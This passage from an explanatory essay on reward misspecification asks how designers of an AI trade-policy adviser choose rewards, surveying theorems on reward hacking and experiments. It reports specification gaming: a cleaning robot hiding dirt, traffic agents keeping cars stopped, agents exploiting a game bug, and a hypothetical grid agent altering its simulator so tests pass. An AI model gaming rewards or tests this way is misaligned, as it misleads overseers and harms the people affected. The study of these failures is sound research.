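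David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. In their example, an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. Even if they are right, the claim is about how an agent becomes capable. However capable the pebble collector became, its behaviour would still be aimed only at collecting pebbles. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, the paper gives no guidance on which reward would suit people's goals.

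### Goals that a single reward cannot express

Markov rewards cannot express some simple goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another example, the agent has two actions and should take a different one in each of two situations.

The same problem arises with even-handedness between allies. Suppose an adviser will face two disputes between allies A and B, and should side with each ally once, in either order. Siding with B instead of A changes the total reward by $x$ in the first dispute and by $y$ in the second. For both fair patterns to earn more than siding with A twice, $x$ and $y$ must both be positive. But then siding with B twice earns the most. Both fair patterns can earn more than both one-sided patterns only if the reward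 in the second dispute depends on what happened in the first.

The designers can fix this case by adding the first decision to the state description, so that the second reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues note that the goal breaks their fifth condition, and they cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the example this way. But someone has to foresee which parts of the past matter, and a description that records more history takes longer to learn from.

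Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a set of acceptable behaviours, and either returns a reward that makes exactly those behaviours the best ones or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen goals, 200 for each setting they tested, and in nearly every setting some of the goals had no suitable reward. The share of goals with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable behaviours became more different from each other. They proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward suits both. So if an adviser learns in a simulator and works in the real economy, a reward that expresses the goal in one may fail to express it in the other.

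Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a single reward can replace an agent's several rewards. They required the single reward to rank all possible policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because they argue that training seldom finds the best policy. By this standard, a single Markov reward can replace a rule for combining rewards only if that rule is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it cannot express maximising the worst average score, ranking goals in strict priority, or improving one goal while keeping another above a minimum.

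A reward can always express a goal that consists of one fixed policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this by assigning +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. Writing such a reward requires knowing the right action in every situation, and a designer who already knew that would not need an adviser.

A designer can still use a single number to choose R. The simulator can keep running totals of both scores in the state description and give the worse one as the reward at the end of each run. Most of these results apply to rewards that can't depend on such totals. The objection in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is harder to design around, because it concerns goals that people cannot rank or measure in a common unit. A minister who was indifferent between P and Q would choose P if its trade score rose slightly. If she still can't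 decide after that improvement, she isn't indifferent, and any single number will imply a preference she doesn't have.

### When people rank the options differently

The designers could avoid choosing weights by letting people vote. Suppose exporters rank the policies P, R, Q from best to worst, people near the border rank them Q, R, P, and a third group of equal size ranks them R, P, Q. R beats both P and Q by two groups to one, so a majority vote picks R, which no weighted sum of the scores can do.

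Majority votes do not always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the people near the border decide that half-measures are worst and rank the options Q, P, R, while the third group now ranks them R, Q, P. A majority then prefers P to R, R to Q and Q to P. Kenneth Arrow studied voting rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator.

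The theorem also applies to indicators, since an indicator that ranks countries works like a voter. In an example from the OECD handbook, 21 indicators rank four countries, and three reasonable rules produce three different winners. Three of the indicators give the order a, b, c, d, five give a, c, b, d, seven give b, d, c, a, and six give c, b, d, a. Country a wins if only first places count, with eight, although 13 indicators put it last. Country b wins with 44 points under the Borda rule, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Country c wins on head-to-head comparisons, since it beats each of the others.

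Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. Harsanyi's sum avoids the problem by also using how strongly people prefer one option to another, and a composite index avoids it by using the distances between scores. This works only if the distances are comparable, so the result depends heavily on the rescaling that turned P into Q in the first table.

### Minimums, priorities and menus

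Designers can set a minimum for one goal instead of fixing an exchange rate between the goals. If the alliance score must be at least 0.60 and the adviser maximises trade within that limit, it recommends R. If the minimum rises to 0.69, R falls short by 0.01 and only Q qualifies, which worsens the trade balance by 2.3% of GDP. NATO's 2% guideline creates the same kind of threshold. If the minimum is above 0.90, nothing qualifies and the adviser needs another instruction.

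It also matters whether the minimum applies to the average over many runs or to every run. If it applies to the average, the adviser can pick P three times out of four and Q the rest of the time. The alliance score then averages exactly 0.60 and trade averages 0.775, but the alliance score is below the minimum in three quarters of the runs. A minimum that has to hold in every run prevents this, but in a realistic simulator almost every government policy carries some risk of losing the alliance. The designers would have to decide how much risk to allow, which sets another exchange rate between the goals.

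Lexical priority ranks options by the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. With the alliance first, the adviser chooses Q, and it would accept any trade deficit to raise the alliance score from 0.90 to 0.91. Exact ties are rare, so trade would almost never affect the choice. Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. If alliance scores within 0.25 of each other count as tied, P beats R on trade and R beats Q on trade, but Q beats P on the alliance.

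A milder version gives the less important goal a small weight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes this approach for agents that search for documents to answer questions. The answer earns between 0 and 1, and progress in finding the right documents adds a bonus of at most 0.25. A fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, but an answer worth 0.5 with full progress beats one worth 0.6 with none. To choose the weight, the researchers tested several on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two attempts with different answer scores. The bonus also let the agent learn from questions on which all its attempts earned the same answer score.

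An adviser's designers could do the same count on saved simulator runs to see how often a trade bonus would outweigh the alliance. They would learn how often the goals conflict, but not how often trade should take priority.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate while the agent learns a set of undominated policies, and a person then chooses among them after seeing the trade-offs. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent learns the set, an overseer selects one policy, the agent carries it out, and the overseer reviews the result. If a new government cares more about trade, it can select P without retraining the agent. It can also see what the previous choice gave up, which it could not see from a single total.

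Separate rewards can also express more goals than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can single out any set of deterministic policies. For the two disputes, one reward could count decisions in favour of A and another those in favour of B, with each count required to be at least one. The proof does not provide a general algorithm for finding suitable rewards.

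The set of undominated options can become very large. If each goal has a score from 0 to 9, there can be at most 10 undominated combinations with two goals, 75 with three, and 55,252 with six, the number of indicators in *TradeWar*. No minister can read a list that long, so someone has to shorten it and could leave out the compromise the minister would have chosen.

Negotiation adds another difficulty. Vamplew and colleagues cite work showing that some games in which players have several goals have no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep. Stable coalitions may also fail to exist, even when everyone knows how each player weighs its goals. An adviser to one member of an alliance could therefore give its minister a clear set of options but be unable to tell her which ones the other members would stick to.

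## What the mathematics says about optimising a proxy

Training an adviser will raise the number its designers chose as the reward, but that number is a proxy for their true objective. Several theorems describe what can happen to the true objective as the proxy rises. They treat the true objective as a second number that the agent never observes, so they don't cover goals that no single number can express. Most also assume a finite set of situations and actions.

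### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the discounted reward that a policy earns on average. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never make things worse.

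The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is incomplete but safe, because cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for leaving one rewarded room dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is not safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

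The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, earns an average of 0.9 a day in proxy reward and 1.9 in true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 in each. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 1.9 to 1.

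Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so policies with equal reward lie on straight, parallel contours. If the contours of two rewards are not parallel, moving in some direction increases one reward and decreases the other. Random policies fill the gaps between the others, so there is always a policy a small step away in that direction.

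Looking only at policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because they too form a region without gaps. Skalse and colleagues found that a finite list of policies does help. They imagined gradually changing the true reward until it reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal the pair ties, and the reward at that point is imperfect but unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected this result by adding the condition that the points for the listed policies must not all lie on one line.

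An adviser that chooses among twelve fixed tariff packages could therefore have an imperfect reward that never misleads it. But the method for constructing such a reward starts from the true reward, which the designers don't have. For an adviser with a free choice of policies, no reward for a narrow task such as improving the trade balance can be guaranteed to be consistent with the public's wider values.

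This guarantee is very demanding, because a single misordered pair of policies breaks it, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find them. Even a policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward counts against the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that a ministry might find more useful. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts as reward hacking only cases where optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. For an adviser, the base policy could be what officials do now.

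### Errors in the simulator

An adviser with a perfect reward can still go wrong if it trains in an imperfect simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result on rewards to this case. If the simulator and the real world rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same score, then some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in the real world. This is true even among nearly optimal policies. Limiting the adviser to a finite list of policies guarantees that a safe imperfect reward exists, but not that a safe imperfect simulator does.

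Small disagreements may not matter, so the same work calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the simulator's probability for any event in the next step and the real probability. The simulator and the real world cannot both favour opposite policies by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

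where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per quarter, the total reward is at most 100. If the designers tolerate disagreements of up to 10, the simulator's probabilities must be right to within about 0.11 percentage points. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and the same tolerance relative to the total, an error of nearly 0.6 points is acceptable.

It is hard to imagine a model of the economy meeting either standard. The formula covers the worst case, so a particular simulator may do much better than that. Still, it shows a drawback of high discount factors that is easy to miss. Designers may choose a high discount factor so that the adviser takes account of a trade agreement's benefits ten years from now, but the adviser then depends much more on the simulator being right.

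### Goals that compete for the same resources

Designers often leave a goal out of the reward because they can't measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people's true utility rises with each of several attributes, but improving any of them uses up limited resources. The agent's proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

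If such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something it gets rewarded for.

Suppose a government divides 100 units of money among exports, jobs and an alliance, and the benefit from each is the square root of the spending on it. It starts with 10, 10 and 80, for a total benefit of 15.3. An adviser rewarded only for the benefit from exports and jobs, the proxy, recommends moving money out of the alliance. The total benefit rises to 17.3 when the three shares are equal. But moving more money still raises the proxy, so the adviser continues until the alliance gets nothing and the total benefit has fallen to 14.1, less than at the start. An early check would have shown the proxy and the total benefit rising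 together.

The loss in this example is limited because an alliance without money is worth zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss has no limit. They consider the set of feasible states that give people at least a chosen level of utility. If this set is closed and bounded for every level, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition means that no attribute can go to an extreme while people stay reasonably well off. It fails if, for instance, a fixed amount of extra exports always makes up for a given weakening of the alliance and uses exactly the resources that the weakening frees.

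In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Every proxy that included only two of these four left people worse off than at the start.

Competition for resources is normal in government, where money, negotiating concessions and parliamentary time are all limited. The assumption that every improvement uses up resources is less realistic. Peace makes trade easier, so an adviser rewarded only for trade would have some reason to protect a peaceful alliance. A parliament would also probably step in long before the alliance's budget reached zero, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent optimises to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person can end up better off by changing the proxy at regular intervals in response to the agent's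 allocation of resources. A government could do this with each annual budget, as long as it notices what the adviser has neglected.

### The angle between the proxy and the goal

Optimising a proxy may still lead to a good policy even if the proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked when optimising such a proxy does harm. They used the same picture, in which policies are points and each reward increases in a particular direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

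The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, because an agent can't be in every good situation all the time. Suppose training begins inside this region and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises as well. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side. The proxy still rises, though more slowly, but the true reward may start to fall. Each new side forces another turn, so a drop becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

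Suppose the angle is 45° and both rewards are scaled so that moving one unit straight uphill gains 1. For paths in a flat plane, the table shows the gain per unit of distance after the path turns away from the proxy's direction.

| Turn | Gain in proxy | Gain in true reward, turning away from the goal | Gain in true reward, turning towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
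| 60° | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.97 |

The designers can see only the gain in the proxy. They don't know which side of the proxy the true reward is on, so they can't tell whether the path has turned towards the true reward or away from it. A turn of 30° is safe either way, but a turn of 60° could lower the true reward. In general, the true reward can start to fall once the turn and the angle between the proxy and the true reward add up to more than 90°.

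### Stopping training early

Karwowski and colleagues turned this geometry into a rule for stopping. If the designers believe that the angle is at most $\theta$, they should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\text{distance from } \pi_i \text{ to } \pi_{i+1}} \;<\; \sin\theta$$

with the proxy scaled as in the table. For an angle of 45° the threshold is 0.71, so training continues after the 30° turn and stops at the 60° one. If the angle really is at most $\theta$, the true reward never falls before training stops. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking as training goes on, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

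The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The last row of the table shows why, as the rule there gives up a possible gain of 0.97 to guard against a loss of 0.26 per unit. Stopping early lost less when the angle was small.

Choosing $\theta$ is the difficult part for an adviser. Designers lose the guarantee if they set it too low, and may do as badly as with no rule, but they give up useful advice if they set it too high. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, if the designers can afford them. Calculating the distance between policies also takes a lot of computation in a large simulator.

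They also found that optimising the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. The environments were small and artificial, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another random reward. Practically all of these proxies were hackable by Skalse and colleagues' strict standard, yet in about four fifths of the experiments no amount of optimisation caused a drop. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for trade or alliance policy.

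### Rewarding a means to an end

Designers sometimes deliberately reward a means to an end because the end itself comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can turn out.

The agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each attempt to leave has a 0.01 chance of taking it to the means state, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the end state, where it earns 100 and then returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states. One cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

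Now suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the end. Under this proxy, cycling earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average that any policy can produce here. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the means has the same effect.

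Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing a state's reward with its value, which is the future reward that the state leads to, compared with the average. Apart from scaling, the mistaken reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ the value, and $\beta$ the degree of confusion. In the example, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small $\beta$ is, the worst outcome follows once the end is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to.

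Learning the reward from people's choices can cause the same mistake. People comparing two short clips of behaviour often favour the one that ends in a promising position. A common learning method assumes that they count only the reward within each clip, so it treats the promise of the final position as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with single-step comparisons and unlimited data, the method learns only the value, so $\beta$ equals 1.

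For example, suppose an adviser is rewarded for alliance stability. The common state is an ordinary quarter, the means is a burdensome alliance against a hostile neighbour, and the end is a peace settlement that makes the alliance unnecessary. If the adviser gets a small reward for every quarter the alliance holds, it could recommend keeping the alliance indefinitely and never settling with the neighbour.

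According to Marklund and colleagues, the problem arises in environments with two properties:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but the reward they bring is well below average.

A peace settlement plausibly has the first property. An alliance less clearly has the second, because an alliance that deters attacks brings a benefit every quarter. Peace talks may fit better, since they take money and attention, can go on for decades, and stop once they succeed. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. If the therapist were rewarded whenever a patient held off for a minute, it could keep asking for one-minute delays forever, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward.

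Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also doubt that a reward learned in practice would be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues point to a safer way to reward progress, from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that showed how to add such rewards without changing the ranking of policies. The designer gives a bonus when the agent reaches a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If the adviser earned 5 when the alliance formed and lost 5 when it ended, it would gain nothing by prolonging the alliance, ignoring discounting.

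### When strong optimisation is useless and when it is disastrous

Designers often penalise an agent for straying from a base policy, in the hope that familiar behaviour is safe. Whether this works depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the base policy's. If very large errors are extremely rare and the errors are unrelated to the goal, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the true outcome. If very large errors are more common, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward while the true outcome is no better than under the base policy.

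Suppose one in a million of the ministry's usual recommendations triggers a harmless reporting error that adds 10 million to the adviser's reward. An adviser that makes such recommendations one time in a thousand gains about 10,000 in average reward. The divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.69 for making a fair coin always land heads. Nearly all of the advice stays the same, so despite the paper's title, optimisation in this case leaves the country no better or worse off.

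Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which optimising a proxy is disastrous. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and receives a reward based only on outcomes. Their baseline is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment, such as an untrained neural network's. Such a policy achieves little but is too incompetent to do much damage. A highly capable agent with an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world in ways that hardly anyone would want. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the baseline's performance and that of the capable agent.

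To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward. In bits, this is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V \log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]$$

where $V$ is the safety threshold. The number $q$ is close to zero if optimising an arbitrary reward almost always ends badly. The number $p$ is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A small $p$ makes the requirement much larger, because the agent can't count on reaching any particular good outcome and the reward has to identify many alternatives.

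With $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ of one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on one's guess about how rare acceptable outcomes are.

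It also assumes that knowing how desirable one outcome is doesn't help in judging any other. But people who know that one famine is bad can be fairly sure that another would be bad too. An extension of the theorem lets an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain huge. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

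In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. In the paper's example, an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An adviser that can only suggest one of a few tariff packages has much less scope to do this than an agent that can rewrite the tests.

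Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, there is a proxy reward that does better than the uninformed baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough, even when the reward contains very little information. The theorem doesn't identify the right level of optimisation pressure for a given proxy, so designers would have to find it by testing.

### How often the conditions hold

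None of these theorems shows how often real policy problems meet its conditions. To estimate this for trade policy, researchers would need a sample of realistic trade problems with the true objective written down for each, but people disagree about what that objective is.

Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. A trade ministry can list the goals missing from its adviser's reward and ask which of them draw on the same budget. It can also look for a rewarded state that the adviser could prolong at a cost. But the ministry can only estimate the angle between the proxy and the true objective from people's judgements, and nobody knows what fraction of possible outcomes would be acceptable.

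The theorems also leave out much of what makes government policy difficult. They assume a fixed environment, although other governments will react to the advice, and they include no minister who can reject a recommendation. A minister could prevent some of the failures, but probably not those in which the proxy and the true objective rise together for years before diverging.

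## Experiments in which the true objective is known

Theorems about proxies describe what can go wrong, but not what trained agents do. To find out, researchers build a simulated task and write both a proxy reward and a true reward, which stands in for the true objective. They train the agent only on the proxy, then score its behaviour with the true reward.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studies a robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so hidden dirt counts as clean. The true reward counts only the loads that reach the bin. After 500 practice runs, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

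Osei then subtracted points whenever the robot hid dirt or finished a run still carrying some, and mixed demonstrations of proper cleaning into its training. The new robot also scored 23 on the proxy, but delivered two of the four loads. The penalty covers every way to cheat here, because dirt that has left the sensor's view is either in the bin, under a rug or still on the robot. A trade ministry, by contrast, can't list every way to improve the trade balance that creates no jobs. The penalty also wasn't enough by itself. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true reward fell back towards the first robot's.

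### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used the same design to study reward hacking systematically. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks: steering a few self-driving cars through motorway traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies by the kind of mistake a designer might make. The last two columns of the table show the number of results for each kind of mistake.

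| Mistake | Example from the traffic task | Proxies tested | Proxies that led to a low true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity for the same goal | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, too small an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so the result of five failures out of nine doesn't show how often proxies fail in general. In the COVID task (the first two rows), a proxy that gave too little weight to health did no harm, but one that left out political cost did. This suggests that a ministry might do better to look for goals missing from its reward than to adjust the weights on those already in it.

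### More capable agents and sudden drops

The main experiment made the agents more capable by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task. Larger agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward.

In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward depended on how long people took to get to work. Small agents let their cars join the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger agents kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars travel at 100 km/h past one stationary car, so the average speed is 95 km/h. If the stationary car joins and everyone slows to 90 km/h, the average falls, but everybody gets to work.

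In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions and conclude that extrapolating from smaller agents will not predict all of them. If a ministry tested a small adviser for years and then replaced it with a larger one, keeping the same reward, it could not rely on the earlier results.

Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, one of the proxies that looked harmless as networks grew lowered the true reward when training ran longer, after an early period in which both rewards rose. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of acceleration left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. Better statistics could likewise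 make a trade adviser's recommendations worse if its reward was wrong.

More capability did help in one case. A Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger agents shot less but flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored higher. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran, which let them survive without flying.

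A bad proxy can still rise and fall with the true reward, so checking the correlation between them may not reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs for each agent, and it was positive in nearly every case, including cases in which optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. They also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward, by measuring how differently each one acted from a smaller agent they trusted. In the COVID task, a detector based on the average difference ranked a bad agent above an acceptable one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A detector based on the range of the differences did so 88% of the time in that task, but only 57% of the time in one of the traffic tasks.

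### A lockdown adviser

The COVID task is the closest of the four to government advice. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built its simulator, a town of 1,000 people who go to work, school, shops and hair salons and infect each other there. Each day the agent sees hospital numbers and imperfect test results. It can then tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions, which run from stage 0 (none) to stage 4. The original reward was

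$$r_t = -0.4\,\max\!\left(\frac{n_t - C}{C},\,0\right) - 0.1\left(\frac{s_t}{4}\right)^{1.5} - 0.02\,|s_t - s_{t-1}|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of critically ill people, $C$ the hospital's capacity and $s_t$ the stage. With a capacity of 10, each patient above the tenth adds a penalty of 0.04 a day. A day at stage 4 adds 0.10, as much as two and a half patients without a bed. Deaths and infections do not appear in the formula, so at a given stage the agent earns the same with ten critically ill people as with none.

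The trained agent beat the researchers' best hand-written plan on every measure over 30 test runs. That plan imposed a strict lockdown for 30 days and then lifted it in ten-day steps. The agent briefly switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40, despite the penalty for changes. Kompella and colleagues call their cost scale for the stages arbitrary and say that policymakers would replace it with real economic costs. They present the work as a proof of concept.

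Their formula has no term for the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues included one in the true reward but not in the proxy, which covered only infections and the severity of restrictions. Larger agents trained on this proxy imposed strict rules earlier than smaller ones, while intensive-care wards were still fairly empty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a proxy with the same omission and describes an agent that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

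It is debatable whether the larger agents in the 2022 study gave bad advice. By acting early, they kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which many public-health officials would welcome. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because rules without visible illness may provoke unrest. The simulator could not have revealed that problem by itself, because it gives each person a probability of ignoring the rules but does not model how an unpopular lockdown makes people less willing to obey. An agent could therefore learn to rely on more compliance than a real government would still have.

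### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, also tests a remedy on these tasks. The agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty measures differences between the two policies' actions. It fails in the diabetes task because giving slightly less insulin each time is only a small change in action, but eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The alternative penalty compares how often the two policies end up in each situation and what they do there.

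This second kind of penalty comes with a guarantee:

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the discounted reward per step, and $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. $\chi^2$ grows as the agent spends more time where the base policy rarely goes. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent does better than the base policy on the true reward.

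Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and officials have recommended an embargo in 2% of quarters. An adviser that recommends one in 20% of quarters, and otherwise behaves like the officials, has a $\chi^2$ of 1.65. The guarantee holds if its proxy reward rises by at least 0.77 standard deviations. The penalty is larger for advice with less precedent. If officials had recommended embargoes in only 0.1% of quarters, $\chi^2$ would be about 40 and the proxy reward would have to rise by 3.8 standard deviations.

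The table gives true rewards from the experiments, as medians of five training runs. All are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, best penalty on situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
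| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy led to far worse results than keeping the base policy. With the best penalty on situations, agents closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks. In the pandemic task they closed only 21%, presumably because good lockdown policies differ more from the base policy. As with early stopping, avoiding the worst outcomes can mean giving up much of the possible gain.

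A foreign ministry could use its officials' current practice as the base policy, but it would need enough records to reproduce that practice in a simulator. It also would not have the true reward, which the researchers used to pick the best strength for each penalty. The theory suggests a strength, $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but to calculate $r$ the ministry would have to score past decisions by the true objective. The guarantee also excludes anything the base policy never does, so it could not cover a new type of treaty.

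### Repairing the proxy

If the base policy is poor, staying close to it keeps the agent poor too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead change the reward. They keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

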